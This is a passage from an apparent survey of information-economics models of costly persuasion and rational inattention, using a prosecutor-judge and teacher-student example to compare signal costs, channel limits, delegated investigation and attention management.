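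Hébert and Woodford (2020), in *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs*, make the same criticism but are more concerned with perception. They group states into overlapping neighbourhoods and assign a higher cost to a signal the better it distinguishes between states in the same neighbourhood. If all the states belong to a single neighbourhood, entropy reduction is a special case. If the states lie on a line, one leading version of the cost is the average Fisher information, which measures how sharply the distribution of messages changes when the state changes slightly. Both this cost and that of Pomatto and colleagues predict that people make more mistakes near a threshold, as they do in perception experiments, whereas the entropy cost predicts that accuracy on either side does not depend on how close the state is to the threshold.

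Hébert and Woodford use the same convex function of beliefs for every prior, so a modeller can concavify exactly as with entropy. For the cost of Pomatto and colleagues, the function changes with the prior, but concavification still works once the prior is fixed. Neither idea of distance matters when the only states are guilt and innocence, because there is only one pair of states to tell apart.

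### Many cases through a noisy channel

So far the prosecutor's message has always reached the judge intact. In *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, Le Treust and Tomala (2017) assume that information is free to produce but limit how much the sender can transmit. The sender faces many identical, independent persuasion problems and sends all his messages through one channel, which may garble them or allow fewer messages than there are problems.

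In the paper's example, a firm pitches projects to investors. Each project is equally likely to be good or bad, and returns +1 if good and −7 if bad, so investors fund a project only if they are at least 7/8 sure it is good. With unlimited communication, the firm gets 57% of its projects funded. If it can send only one two-valued message for every two projects, and uses it to describe one project and ignore the other, it gets 29% funded. It gets 33% funded by describing the pair jointly. It then sends the favourable message always when both projects are good, never when both are bad, and one time in six when only one is good. After that message, each project is 7/8 likely to be good, so the investors fund both. By describing larger batches jointly, still with one message per two projects, the firm can approach 52%.

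The figure of 52% comes from information theory. The capacity of a channel is the most mutual information that one use of it can carry. A two-valued channel has a capacity of ln 2 nats if it is noiseless and ln 2 − H(ε) if it flips each message with probability ε. The receiver cannot learn more from a batch of messages than the total capacity allows, so the information per case is at most B, the capacity multiplied by the number of uses per case. The sender's average payoff therefore cannot exceed the most he could get in a single problem from a signal that removes at most B nats of uncertainty.

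Le Treust and Tomala then prove that the sender can get as close to this bound as he likes. For each case in the batch, he chooses a message according to the best signal within the budget. If the batch is long enough, Shannon's coding theorems let him encode the whole list of messages so that the receiver can recover nearly all of it despite the noise. The hard part of the proof is showing that her beliefs end up close to those the intended messages would have produced, so that she acts as he planned.

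The remaining problem is concavification with a limit on information, and it has the same solution as one with a price. With v̂ for the sender's payoff at each posterior and cav for concavification, the limiting payoff is

the minimum over t ≥ 0 of cav(v̂ + tH)(μ₀) − t[H(μ₀) − B].

The multiplier t is the marginal value of capacity to the sender. He chooses the signal he would choose if each nat reduced his payoff by t.

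Suppose the prosecutor sends one two-valued message per defendant, and a clerk reverses a quarter of them at random. In a single case he can win a conviction at most 45% of the time. The channel carries at most 0.131 nats per message, and over a long list of cases he can approach a conviction rate of 55%, with a posterior of about 0.06 after i. He would choose the same investigation at an entropy price of k = 1.32, although here he pays nothing. His best signal under free information uses only 0.195 nats. If the clerk reversed fewer than about one message in five, the channel could carry that much, so the equivalent price would be zero and the prosecutor could approach the full 60% over a long enough list.

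One noisy message can never make the investors more than 75% sure of a project, so a firm with a single project gets no funding. With the same amount of noise, a firm with many projects can get close to 30% of them funded.

Le Treust and Tomala suggest that this helps justify mutual information as a measure of cost, since their model does not assume it. The justification is limited because the price depends on the prior and the payoffs, so it is not a fixed feature of the channel. The result also requires many identical cases and a receiver who can decode a long message without effort. If the court hears one defendant at a time, the figure stays at 45%.

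Scarce capacity can also make an extra message worthwhile. Suppose exactly one of two rival projects is good, and the firm wants investment in either. At the same noise level, its best plan with two messages gets an investment 30% of the time. Adding a third message that leaves the investors at even odds raises this to 41%, because giving no information in some cases saves capacity for the others.

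### A fixed list of messages

A bank's loan officer may know a great deal about a borrower but has to choose one of the bank's internal grades. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2019) studies a sender with a fixed number of messages, M. Each message arrives without noise and can be perfectly precise, so the sender is limited only by the number of messages. His best payoff is the highest expected payoff he can get by splitting the prior into at most M posteriors.

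With two messages, both posteriors lie on a line through the prior. For each such line, the sender can treat its two ends as if they were the only states and concavify along it, then choose the best line. With three messages he searches over planes, and so on.

The cap has no effect once M reaches the number of states or the number of actions, whichever is smaller, so it never binds on a prosecutor with one defendant and two possible verdicts. It does bind if he has ten equally likely suspects, exactly one of them guilty, and the judge convicts anyone whose probability of guilt reaches 0.5. With two messages, he can name only one suspect. He names that suspect whenever the suspect is guilty, which is 10% of the time, and in another 10% of cases when someone else is guilty, so the judge convicts 20% of the time. A third message raises the rate to 40% and a fourth to 60%. With five, he no longer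 needs a message that leads to acquittal and can always name one of the first five suspects, choosing at random when the culprit is among the other five. The judge then always convicts.

Aybas and Turkel show that in any persuasion problem where the sender's worst payoff is zero, adding one message to the M he already has can raise his payoff by at most 2/(M − 1) times its current value. The last step, from four messages to five, reaches this limit, since two thirds of 60% is the 40 percentage points he gains. By the eleventh message, the limit falls to about a fifth of the current payoff. Any one message may still be worth nothing, or more than the one before it.

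### Charges on the message

A sender may also face a cost for sending a particular message, regardless of how much information it carries. Suppose the prosecutor pays a fee of 0.5 each time he sends g, perhaps to file an indictment. His payoff falls from 0.60 to 0.30, but he runs the same investigation and still wins 60% of cases, because a conviction is worth more to him than the fee. An entropy price of k = 2 also leaves him with 0.30, but it cuts convictions to 50% of cases.

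Message costs matter more when they are costs of lying. In *Bayesian persuasion with costly messages* (2021), Anh Nguyen and Teck Yong Tan let the sender see the result privately before he chooses what to report, and the cost of each report can depend on the result. If reporting g after seeing i costs the prosecutor at least 1, the value of a conviction, he has no reason to lie and still gets a conviction 60% of the time. If it costs less, he is tempted to report g whatever the result, just as he is when he cannot commit. A large enough penalty for false reports can therefore replace the assumption that he commits to honest reporting.

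In Arianna Degan and Ming Li's 2021 model, as Jiang describes it, a privately informed sender chooses among noisy signals that differ only in precision, and more precise signals cost more. Much of the effect of such a model can come from the limited choice of signals rather than from their cost. If the prosecutor has no private information and must use a test that is equally accurate for the guilty and the innocent, the judge will convict on it only when it is at least 70% accurate. At 70%, she convicts 42% of defendants. Greater accuracy would lower that rate, so the prosecutor would not choose a more accurate test even if it cost nothing.

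### Searching for the right facts

Even a sender who already has all the information and pays no fees must work out what to disclose. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, treats this as a computational problem. The sender holds a set of true facts and discloses some of them. The receiver updates on what he discloses and draws no conclusion from what he leaves out. The problem is to determine whether any selection of facts would raise her belief in his claim to a given threshold. With 30 facts there are more than a billion possible selections, and a fact that helps in one may hurt in another.

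Wojtowicz states that the problem is NP-complete. A persuasive selection is quick to check, but a method that could always find one quickly would also quickly solve a large class of problems that computer scientists believe have no quick solution. The published proof contains an error, because it sets the threshold at certainty and assumes that the claim is consistent with every fact. Under those assumptions, disclosing everything is always at least as good as disclosing less, so no search is needed.

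The conclusion still holds, but with a different proof. Suppose each fact rules out several innocent explanations but also one of the ways the defendant could have committed the crime. Suppose also that one innocent explanation remains whatever the prosecutor discloses. He has to rule out all the other innocent explanations using few enough facts to leave enough guilty scenarios. With suitable probabilities, this is the set-cover problem, which is NP-complete.

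This is a worst-case result, and Wojtowicz points out that some selections are easy. For example, someone who wants to make an average look high can report only the highest numbers. The receiver is also more trusting than the judge in a persuasion game, who knows how the prosecutor chose his evidence and would ask what he had left out. The result helps explain why lawyers are expensive and why Wojtowicz expects AI to change the economics of persuasion, but it does not give the cost of any particular signal.

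### Hiring an investigator

In *Moral Hazard in Delegated Bayesian Persuasion*, Youmbi Fotso, Chen and Zhu (2026) study a principal who hires an intermediary to choose and pay for the experiment. The principal cannot see which experiment the intermediary runs, and can make payment depend only on the receiver's action. Their examples of intermediaries include credit rating agencies, consultants and AI auditors. The intermediary cannot falsify or hide the result, so the moral hazard is limited to the choice of experiment.

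If payments can take any value, positive or negative, the cheapest way to obtain an experiment costs the principal

the intermediary's outside option − the intermediary's own benefit from the outcome + the cost of the experiment.

Hidden effort adds nothing to this bill. The damage comes from experiments that no payment rule can induce.

In the courtroom example, suppose an investigator bears the entropy cost at k = 2, does not care about the verdict and could earn nothing elsewhere. The prosecutor can pay 0.70 after a conviction and charge 0.30 after an acquittal. The difference is 1, which is the prosecutor's own value for a conviction, so the investigator chooses the same investigation the prosecutor would have chosen. The judge convicts 50% of the time, the average payment is 0.20, which equals the cost of the investigation, and the prosecutor keeps 0.30 as before.

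The outcome depends heavily on whether the prosecutor can charge the investigator for an acquittal. If the prosecutor can only pay a bonus for convictions, his best bonus is about 0.45. The investigator then does less work, the conviction rate falls to about 34%, and the prosecutor keeps 0.18.

A prosecutor who wanted verdicts to be just would have a worse problem, even with unrestricted payments. At k = 0.5 he would like an investigation that leaves the judge's probability of guilt at either 0.12 or 0.88. But the investigator earns the same for a conviction at 0.5 as for one at 0.88, and the stronger evidence costs more to produce, so no payment that depends only on the verdict will get him that investigation. Youmbi Fotso and colleagues contrast their model with earlier work by Mark Whitmeyer and Kun Zhang, in which payment can also depend on the true state and efficient investigation becomes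 possible. A court could pay investigators this way only if it found out whether the defendant was guilty.

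## When the receiver pays to read the sender's message

A judge with a thousand-page file may skim it, even if the prosecutor produced the evidence at no cost and it reached her intact. Bloedel and Segal (2019), in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, study a sender who knows the receiver will do this. He needs a signal that she finds worth reading and that leads her to the action he wants. One of their examples is an employee deciding whether to give the boss all the details or an executive summary.

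### Reading as a choice

The sender first commits to a signal. The receiver sees the signal and decides, before any message arrives, how closely to read. Formally, she chooses a rule that turns each message into a perception, with whatever errors she is willing to accept. The message then arrives, and she perceives it, updates her belief about the state, and takes one of two actions.

In Bloedel and Segal's model, the state is a number s, the receiver's gain from acting rather than not acting, so she wants to act when s is positive. The sender gets α + βs if she acts and nothing if she doesn't. If α is 0 and β is 1, the two have the same interests. If α is 1 and β is 0, he wants her to act whatever the value of s, as the prosecutor does.

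In the courtroom, s is 1 for a guilty defendant and −1 for an innocent one. If reading a message correctly would give the judge a posterior probability μ of guilt, convicting is worth x = 2μ − 1 to her on average. Only this average matters for her decision, so Bloedel and Segal label each message by its x.

Reading costs λ times the mutual information between the message and the perception. This quantity has two parts:

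I(message; perception) = I(state; perception) + I(message; perception | state).

What the receiver learns from the message consists of what she learns about the state and what she learns about noise the sender added, such as the random assignment of some innocent defendants to g. It can be divided this way because the state affects her perception only through the message. The sender's choice of signal therefore affects the receiver's cost of reading.

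Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Optimal Attention Management*, instead charge the receiver only for learning about the state.

Her best way of reading follows the logit rule for rational inattention. After a message worth x, she convicts with probability

p(x) = P · exp(x/λ) / [P · exp(x/λ) + 1 − P],

where P is her overall probability of convicting. The slope of this curve is p(1 − p)/λ. It is steepest where p is one half, so she distinguishes most finely between messages that leave her torn, and hardly at all between messages that all point firmly the same way.

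P depends on the whole signal, because it has to equal the average of p(x) over the messages. With two messages there is a simple formula. Suppose g occurs with probability τ, convicting after g gains her r, and convicting after i loses her ℓ. Then

P = τ/(1 − exp(−ℓ/λ)) − (1 − τ)/(exp(r/λ) − 1).

If the result is negative she acquits everyone without reading, and if it is above 1 she convicts everyone.

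### Why a recommendation is not enough

When reading is free, the sender can simply recommend an action, a result known as the obedience principle. Bloedel and Segal report in the abstract of *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2021), a later version of their paper, that the principle fails when reading is costly, because the receiver would sometimes ignore the recommendation.

The signal that works best for the prosecutor when information is free fails if the judge faces any reading cost, however small. Even reading it perfectly would leave her no better off than acquitting everyone, so she does not read it, and his conviction rate drops from 60% to zero.

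He has to make g more convincing to get her to read the file. If λ is 0.2, she ignores the file unless the posterior after g is above about 0.56. His best choice is a posterior of 0.75, which he gets by sending g for all the guilty and one in seven of the innocent. She then convicts 87% of the time after g and 0.4% of the time after i, so she convicts 35% of defendants overall. Her reading gives her 0.476 nats of information, 0.263 about guilt and 0.213 about which innocent defendants drew g.

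If reading were free, the prosecutor could replace his signal with a recommendation of the verdict the judge would reach, and she would follow it. This is the usual proof of the obedience principle. Here she would have to read the recommendation too, and she would read it imperfectly. If he switched to a signal that recommends conviction exactly as often as she now convicts, for the same mix of defendants, her conviction rate would fall from 35% to 29%.

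The prosecutor's best signal always makes i conclusive proof of innocence, and the posterior after g rises with the cost of reading:

| λ | Posterior after g | Convictions after g | Convictions overall | Judge's payoff after reading costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 100% | 60% | 0.700 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 92% | 43% | 0.763 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 87% | 35% | 0.776 |
| 0.41 | 1 | 80% | 26% | 0.784 |
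| 0.5 | 1 | 70% | 24% | 0.758 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 36% | 14% | 0.713 |
| 1.18 or more | any | 0% | 0% | 0.700 |

Once λ reaches about 0.41, the prosecutor reveals everything, although he still cares only about convictions. When he pays for the evidence himself, a higher cost instead leads him to investigate less. Bloedel and Segal find that, more generally, higher attention costs tend to make the sender's signal more informative.

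The judge is better off when reading has a moderate cost than when it is free. If reading is free, the prosecutor can give her evidence that is barely persuasive, and she gains nothing from it. If reading is costly, he has to let her gain enough from the evidence to make reading it worthwhile. Her payoff is highest at the lowest cost that leads him to reveal everything. Above that cost, he has nothing more to reveal, so further increases only hurt her.

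These results depend on the judge choosing how to read in response to the signal. Other models take the receiver's errors as given. *Less Rational, More Transparent* (Feng, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studies online platforms whose users follow a logit rule with a fixed sensitivity to payoffs. An indifferent user does what the platform wants half the time. Under the signal the prosecutor would send if information were free, a judge who followed this rule, with the sensitivity that corresponds to a λ of 0.2, would convict 30% of defendants, whereas a rationally inattentive judge would convict none.

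Feng and colleagues also find that less responsive users should get more information. But a prosecutor who treated the response curve as fixed would underestimate how much information to give. He would set the posterior after g at about 0.68 and expect a conviction rate of 38%. A judge who chose how to read the file would convict only 33% of defendants, because she would see that the file had become less useful and read it less carefully.

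### When both want the right decision

Suppose the prosecutor wants the verdict to be just, as the judge does, but gives no weight to the effort she spends reading. He would tell her everything if she read perfectly, but because she doesn't, he can often get better verdicts by telling her less. In the 2021 version, Bloedel and Segal find that his best signal fully reveals the low-stakes states, where the two actions are nearly equal in value, and merges states with higher stakes.

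The courtroom example needs more states to show this. Suppose λ is 1 and a case may be petty, middling or serious, with a wrong verdict causing a loss of 0.5, 2 or 6 respectively. The three kinds of case are equally likely, and so are guilt and innocence. The judge doesn't know which kind she has until she reads the file.

The prosecutor could give her the full facts. He could instead write a summary that says whether the defendant is guilty and whether the case is petty, but doesn't distinguish middling cases from serious ones. Or he could just recommend a verdict.

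| | Full facts | Middling and serious merged | Bare recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts in petty cases | 38% | 38% | 5.6% |
| Wrong verdicts in middling cases | 12% | 1.8% | 5.6% |
| Wrong verdicts in serious cases | 0.2% | 1.8% | 5.6% |
| Average cost of wrong verdicts | 0.147 | 0.111 | 0.157 |
| Attention (nats) | 0.345 | 0.412 | 0.479 |
| Cost of wrong verdicts and reading together | 0.492 | 0.523 | 0.636 |

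The summary works by making her treat middling cases as more important. She can't tell them from serious ones, so she reads both as if a wrong verdict meant a loss of 4, the average for the two kinds of case. Her error rate falls by ten percentage points in middling cases and rises by less than two in serious ones.

The merger raises the receiver's total attention because her attention to each message has a ceiling of 0.693 nats, the amount she needs to know for certain which way the message points. With the full facts, she uses 0.676 nats on a serious case, so lowering the stakes there reduces her attention only slightly. She uses only 0.328 on a middling case, which leaves much more room for her to read closely. After the merger, she uses 0.603 on each.

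Adding petty cases to the merger is a mistake, even though it raises her attention further. The sender wants her attention on the serious cases, but much of the extra attention goes to cases where a wrong verdict hardly matters. The average stakes also drop to 2.83, so she makes more errors in the serious cases. The bare recommendation gets the most attention of the three options and produces the worst verdicts.

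When guilt and innocence are symmetric, as here, the benefit of her reading a message with stakes x is proportional to x · tanh(x/2λ). This curve is convex up to stakes of about 2.4λ and concave above that. Merging messages raises the average benefit where the curve is concave and lowers it where the curve is convex, so the gains come from merging high-stakes messages.

The judge would prefer the full facts. The summary reduces her losses from wrong verdicts by 0.036 but increases her reading effort by 0.067. She could always read a full file as if it were a summary, so withholding information can't make her better off once her effort is counted. Withholding helps the sender because he benefits from her better decisions without bearing the effort of reading.

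Descriptions of the result use the word "intermediate" in two ways. In *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, a plain-language account, Bloedel writes that the sender gives full information about "intermediate" states and withholds it about "extreme" ones. Here the states are ranked from those where acting would be disastrous to those where it would be excellent, so the intermediate states are the low-stakes ones, where the choice hardly matters. In the 2021 abstract, the sender merges "intermediate- and high-stakes states", and "intermediate" describes how much the choice matters. On either description, the sender gives clear advice where the right action is obvious and leaves the receiver to work out the close calls.

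### Two cases where full disclosure is best

The argument for withholding information depends on the receiver being able to change her total attention. Bloedel and Segal show that a sender with the same interests should reveal everything if the receiver instead has a fixed budget of attention, which she can use at no cost but cannot exceed.

The receiver can form any perception that a partial signal allows by starting from the full facts and adding the noise herself. This never uses more of her attention budget, and it uses less if the partial signal would have made her track the sender's noise. The full facts therefore give her at least as many ways to use her attention, and she picks the one that leads to the best decisions, which the sender also wants. If the judge in the last example had a fixed budget of 0.412 nats, exactly what she uses on the summary, the full facts would reduce the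 loss from wrong verdicts from 0.111 under the summary to 0.091.

Full disclosure is also best if there are only two states, guilty and innocent. The prosecutor can then withhold information only by sending the same message for some guilty defendants and some innocent ones. This gives the receiver less to gain from reading the message closely, and it adds noise for her to track. With several states, he can instead withhold how serious a case is while still saying whether the defendant is guilty.

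Lipnowski and colleagues, in whose model learning the state itself is costly for the receiver, also find that full disclosure is best with two states. They explain that information then has only one use, telling the two states apart, so the receiver cannot misuse it. With more states, she may focus on the wrong question. Bloedel and Segal give examples with three or more states and only two actions in which full disclosure is strictly worse than withholding some information.

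In the original courtroom at λ = 0.2, a judge with the full facts reaches the right verdict 99% of the time, compared with 87% under the signal that the conviction-seeking prosecutor prefers.

### When the sender wants to induce mistakes

A sender whose interests differ from the receiver's also has to win her attention, which is why the prosecutor makes g more convincing as λ rises. In Bloedel and Segal's model, the sender may also provide detail about states in which the two disagree, because it makes her more likely to mistakenly take the action he wants. In Bloedel's example, an online shop that maximizes revenue gives customers detailed information that distracts them, so they buy more low-quality products.

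Suppose some wrongful convictions are worse than others. Half the innocent defendants would face a small fine, and convicting one of them lowers the judge's payoff by 0.2. The other half would face a long prison sentence, and the loss is 1.8. The average loss is still 1. Convicting a guilty defendant still raises the judge's payoff by 1, the prior probability of guilt is still 0.3, and λ is 0.5. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and doesn't care which kind.

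| What the judge receives | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted (fine) | Innocent convicted (prison) | Convictions overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full facts, free to read | 100% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Guilt or innocence only | 70% | 4% | 4% | 24% |
| Full facts | 78% | 24% | 1% | 32% |
| Prosecutor's best signal | 63% | 42% | 1% | 34% |

An inattentive judge uses the distinction between the two kinds of innocent defendant to decide where to be careful, although a judge who read perfectly would ignore it and acquit both. Once the file shows whether a defendant faces a fine or prison, the inattentive judge becomes careless about the fines and convicts 24% of the innocent defendants who face one. She also becomes more careful about the prison cases, but she already rarely made mistakes there, so the prosecutor loses few convictions.

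The response curve p(x) is convex where she is likely to acquit, so splitting one message into a milder and a stronger one with the same average raises the average conviction rate. The split also makes her more willing to convict overall, because her worst errors are easier to avoid. This raises P and shifts the whole curve up, so she also convicts more of the guilty.

The prosecutor's best signal uses three messages, although there are only two verdicts. One message covers all the guilty defendants and 45% of the innocent defendants who face a fine. The second covers the remaining innocent defendants who face a fine, and the third covers the innocent defendants who face prison. The last two messages both lead to acquittal, but merging them would lower his conviction rate from 34% to 26%.

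Other forms of limited attention lead to similar signals. Feng and colleagues find that the platform should pool the options most favourable to its purpose under one label, such as a quality badge, and reveal each of the others individually. In *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2024), the receiver has to exert effort to access the sender's information, and the sender again censors the favourable states.

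In the table, inattention helps a prosecutor who has to hand over the full facts, since an inattentive judge convicts 32% of defendants and an attentive one convicts 30%. It never helps a prosecutor who is free to design the evidence, because he could send an attentive judge whatever message an inattentive judge would end up perceiving, and she would reach the same verdicts. He can usually do better. In this example, he could get an attentive judge to convict 78% of defendants by sending the same message for all the guilty, all the fine cases and some of the prison cases.

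The added detail leaves the judge slightly better off. When the full facts replace a file that reports only guilt or innocence, her payoff, net of the effort of reading, rises from 0.76 to 0.78. She makes more wrongful convictions, but most are low-stakes ones that she has decided are not worth the effort of avoiding. The innocent defendants who pay the fines might not consider this an improvement, and her payoff reflects their losses only to the extent that she cares about them.

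### Without commitment

Without commitment, a prosecutor who always wants a conviction cannot persuade the judge of anything. Bloedel and Segal show that even a sender who wants exactly what the receiver wants has trouble being believed.

Suppose the prosecutor knows that the defendant is guilty and that the case is of middling seriousness. The judge reads messages more carefully when she thinks a case is serious, which makes her more likely to convict this defendant. The prosecutor wants a conviction, so he says the case is serious. He would say the same in a petty case, and if the defendant were innocent he would understate the seriousness. Before long, the judge can't learn how serious a case is from what he says.

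Without commitment, the sender can credibly convey only the sign of the state, which determines whether the receiver should convict. He has no reason to lie about that, so she can believe his recommendation, but she can't believe anything he says about how much the verdict matters. In the example with three kinds of case, he can therefore give only the bare recommendation, and the average loss from wrong verdicts is 0.157. Committing to the better summary would reduce that loss to 0.111, and even committing to reveal everything would reduce it to 0.147.

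In the standard model, a sender and receiver who agree about everything don't need commitment, because he can tell her the truth and she can believe it. Here they agree about the verdict but disagree about how much effort she should put into reaching it.

### The effect of wording

Mutual information depends only on how often each message occurs in each state and how often the receiver confuses one message with another, not on what the messages look like. A prosecutor could write "g" instead of "guilty", change the typeface, or replace one message with two synonyms used at random, and the judge's best way of reading would cost the same. She doesn't need to tell the synonyms apart, because she can treat them as the same message.

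This makes the model easier to solve, but it is a questionable description of reading, since real messages, like the 49 and 51 balls, can be hard to tell apart. Bloedel and Segal recognize that the sender's "language" can matter when the cost of attention is not mutual information. Bloedel writes that the sender may do best to simplify the language or to complicate it, depending on the form of the cost, without changing the information it conveys. An online shop might do this by changing the colour or font of a product description.

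Whether the prosecutor wants reading to be easy or hard depends on what the judge would do if she didn't read. At a prior of 0.3, she acquits unless something in the file persuades her otherwise, so he wants the evidence of guilt to be easy to read. At a prior of 0.6, she convicts by default. If he had to give her the full facts in that case, he could gain by deliberately making them harder to read.

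## Why a well-meaning sender withholds information

In Bloedel and Segal's model, a sender who wants the receiver to make good decisions may merge messages because she must spend effort decoding whatever he sends. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) shows that such a sender may still do best to withhold some facts even when the receiver's effort depends only on what she learns about the state.

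### Supplying data

The sender chooses a signal, which is a body of data such as a case file or lesson notes, and makes it available to the receiver. She may use any garbling of it, so she can skim, skip sections or blur fine distinctions, but she can't learn anything the data don't contain. She incurs a posterior-separable cost for the garbling she chooses, then takes the best action given what she learns. The sender values a good decision exactly as she does but bears none of the cost of her attention. Lipnowski and colleagues compare him to a teacher who cares about a student's results, or a doctor who wants a patient to make a sound medical choice.

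Because the receiver's cost depends only on what she learns about the state, the sender can do the garbling for her. If she would read a full file carelessly and learn only part of it, he can give her a report containing just that part. She will read all of it, because she could have chosen any garbling of the report when she had the file, and she chose this one. He can therefore limit his search to signals that she reads in full, and he never needs more messages than there are states. This argument fails when decoding the messages is itself costly for her.

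### Why two states leave nothing to gain

In their main theorem, Lipnowski and colleagues show that providing full information is best for the sender in every decision problem if and only if there are two states.

Suppose a prosecutor wants just verdicts and the judge has λ = 0.5. Given the complete file, she reads until her probability of guilt is 0.12 or 0.88. If he weakens the evidence of guilt so that it can raise this probability no higher than 0.7, she studies the evidence of innocence less closely, although he hoped she would study it more closely to compensate. Her lower posterior rises to 0.14, and she reaches the right verdict 81% of the time instead of 88%.

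The general argument uses the graph of the receiver's payoff, net of attention costs, against her belief. When all the facts are available to her, she chooses two posteriors at which a straight line touches the graph while lying on or above it everywhere. If she instead reads any partial signal in full, with posteriors a and b, the line joining the points on the graph at a and b must lie on or above the graph between them. Otherwise, she would prefer to learn something else from the same signal.

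Suppose a were lower than m, the low posterior she chooses with all the facts. The second line meets the graph at a and at b, so it is no higher than the first line at those points. The first line meets the graph at m, which lies between a and b, so the second line is no lower there. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so these must be the same line, and she would have been equally willing to go down to a with the full facts. The same reasoning applies to b. Ties aside, a partial signal therefore never spreads her beliefs further than the full facts do, and the sender wants them spread as far as possible because the effort of paying attention falls only on her.

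*Essays in Dynamic Games and Information Economics*, a Berkeley doctoral dissertation, notes in a chapter based on joint work with Lipnowski and Mathevet that the receiver typically pays less than full attention even when full information is best. In that case, the sender cannot get her to learn more by withholding information.

With three states, a belief has two independent parts, so the possible beliefs fill a triangle and the argument about crossing lines no longer works. If the receiver picks a question that is easy for her but helps little with the decision, the sender can get her to pick another by withholding the information needed to answer the easy one. Full disclosure can still be best in some problems with three states, but no longer in all of them.

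### When the receiver reads everything

In a 2022 sequel, Lipnowski and colleagues work out what the sender should withhold in a version of the model with simple algebra. The state is a number θ, and the receiver chooses a number a and loses (a − θ)², so her best action is her expectation of θ. Attention reduces her payoff by κ times the expected squared distance between her posterior and her prior, where each belief is a vector of state probabilities. This equals κ times the expected fall in residual variance.

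Suppose a signal has two messages, which lead to beliefs v and v′ and actions a and a′. The first message has probability w. If she ignores the difference between them, her expected loss rises by w(1 − w)(a − a′)², and she saves κw(1 − w)‖v − v′‖² in attention. The factor w(1 − w) appears in both, so she pays full attention exactly when

|a − a′| ≥ √κ · ‖v − v′‖.

The left side is the change in her action, and the right side is √κ times the distance between the two beliefs. Reading partially is never strictly better than both reading fully and not reading at all, because blurring the two messages shrinks both sides in the same proportion.

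If there are more messages, none of them redundant, the sender can rank them by the action each leads to and check only that each step between neighbours is worth reading. Every longer jump is then worth reading too, because the changes in action add up along the ranking, while the distance between two beliefs is at most the sum of the steps between them.

### The teacher's report

In the leading example, a student takes an exam on statements that are true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). Suppose the three are equally likely. She may answer with any number from −1 to 1 and loses the square of the gap between her answer and the correct one. The teacher designs the lesson to maximize the student's expected score. If the student learns nothing, she answers 0 every time and loses 0.667 on average.

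Any two certain beliefs are √2 apart. Distinguishing true from false changes her answer by 2, so it is worth her attention if κ is at most 2. Distinguishing true from uncertain changes her answer by only 1, so it is worth her attention only if κ is at most 0.5.

Up to 0.5, the teacher reveals everything and she learns all of it. If he still reveals everything above 0.5, she sorts every statement into "leaning true" or "leaning false", assigning the uncertain ones at random, and answers 2/3 or −2/3. Her average loss jumps from 0 to 0.222.

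The teacher can avoid most of this by downplaying, which means reporting some of the true and false statements as uncertain. Take κ = 0.7, and let z be the probability that a statement is really uncertain when he reports it as such. After "uncertain" she answers 0, since true and false are still equally likely. After "true" she answers 1. The change in her action is 1, and the squared distance between the two beliefs is

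z² + ((1 + z)/2)² + ((1 − z)/2)² = (1 + 3z²)/2.

She therefore reads the difference if 1 ≥ κ(1 + 3z²)/2, or

z² ≤ (2 − κ)/(3κ).

At κ = 0.7 the right side is 0.619, so z can be at most 0.787. If the teacher reports a fraction π of the true and false statements as uncertain, Bayes' rule gives z = (1/3)/(1/3 + 2π/3) = 1/(1 + 2π). Setting this equal to 0.787 gives π = 0.135, the smallest fraction that keeps her reading. The true and false statements he reports as uncertain are therefore 9% of all statements. She answers 0 to these and gets everything else right, for an average loss of 0.090.

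Downplaying works because it brings the beliefs after "uncertain" and "true" closer together, from 1.41 apart to 1.20, without narrowing the gap between her answers. It also makes her shortcut of assigning the "uncertain" statements at random less effective, because some true statements now end up among the false and she can justify answers of only 0.58 and −0.58. She is not deceived, because she knows the teacher's rule and takes "uncertain" to mean "uncertain with probability 0.787".

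As κ rises, the teacher has to downplay more. At κ = 0.857 he would report a quarter of the true and false statements as uncertain, and from there he does better by exaggerating. He reports every uncertain statement as true (reporting them all as false would work equally well) and still reports false statements as false. She answers 0.5 after "true" and −1 after "false". Lipnowski and colleagues call this separating exaggeration, because she still learns the state for certain from one of the two messages. Her answers differ by 1.5 and the squared distance between her beliefs is also 1.5, so she reads the report in full up to κ = 1.5.

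Above that value of κ, the teacher must also report some of the uncertain statements as false. The two messages then differ less in how much doubt they leave, a difference that takes the student effort to learn but is of little use to her. At κ = 2 he splits the uncertain statements evenly between the two messages, and above 2 nothing he could report is worth her attention.

| κ | Teacher's best report | Loss from answers | Loss from answers under full disclosure | Loss plus effort | Loss plus effort under full disclosure |
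|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Everything | 0 | 0 | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| 0.7 | 13.5% of true and false reported as uncertain | 0.090 | 0.222 | 0.451 | 0.378 |
| 1 | All uncertain reported as true | 0.167 | 0.222 | 0.500 | 0.444 |
| 1.75 | 83% of uncertain reported as true, 17% as false | 0.200 | 0.222 | 0.667 | 0.611 |
| Above 2 | Nothing | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

She makes large but rare mistakes under downplaying and smaller, much more common ones under exaggeration. At κ = 1, exaggeration leaves her off by 0.5 on two thirds of the statements.

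The outer limits, 0.5 and 2, are the same for any prior, but the two limits between them depend on how common uncertain statements are. If only one statement in ten is uncertain and the rest are split evenly between true and false, the teacher downplays until κ is about 1.05 and uses separating exaggeration until about 1.94. If true statements are more common than false ones, he reports the uncertain ones as false, because merging them with the smaller group does less damage.

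The best report fails if κ is even slightly higher than the teacher thinks. At κ = 0.7, the student is indifferent between reading the report in full and using her shortcut, and we assume that she reads it. If κ is actually 0.71, she takes the shortcut and loses 0.335, which is worse than the 0.222 she would lose with the full facts. A teacher who is unsure of κ should therefore downplay more than the formula requires. If he reports 20% of the true and false statements as uncertain, she reads everything for any κ up to 0.79 and loses 0.133. She switches abruptly because the quadratic cost makes her attention to any one distinction all or nothing. With an entropy cost, she would reduce her attention gradually.

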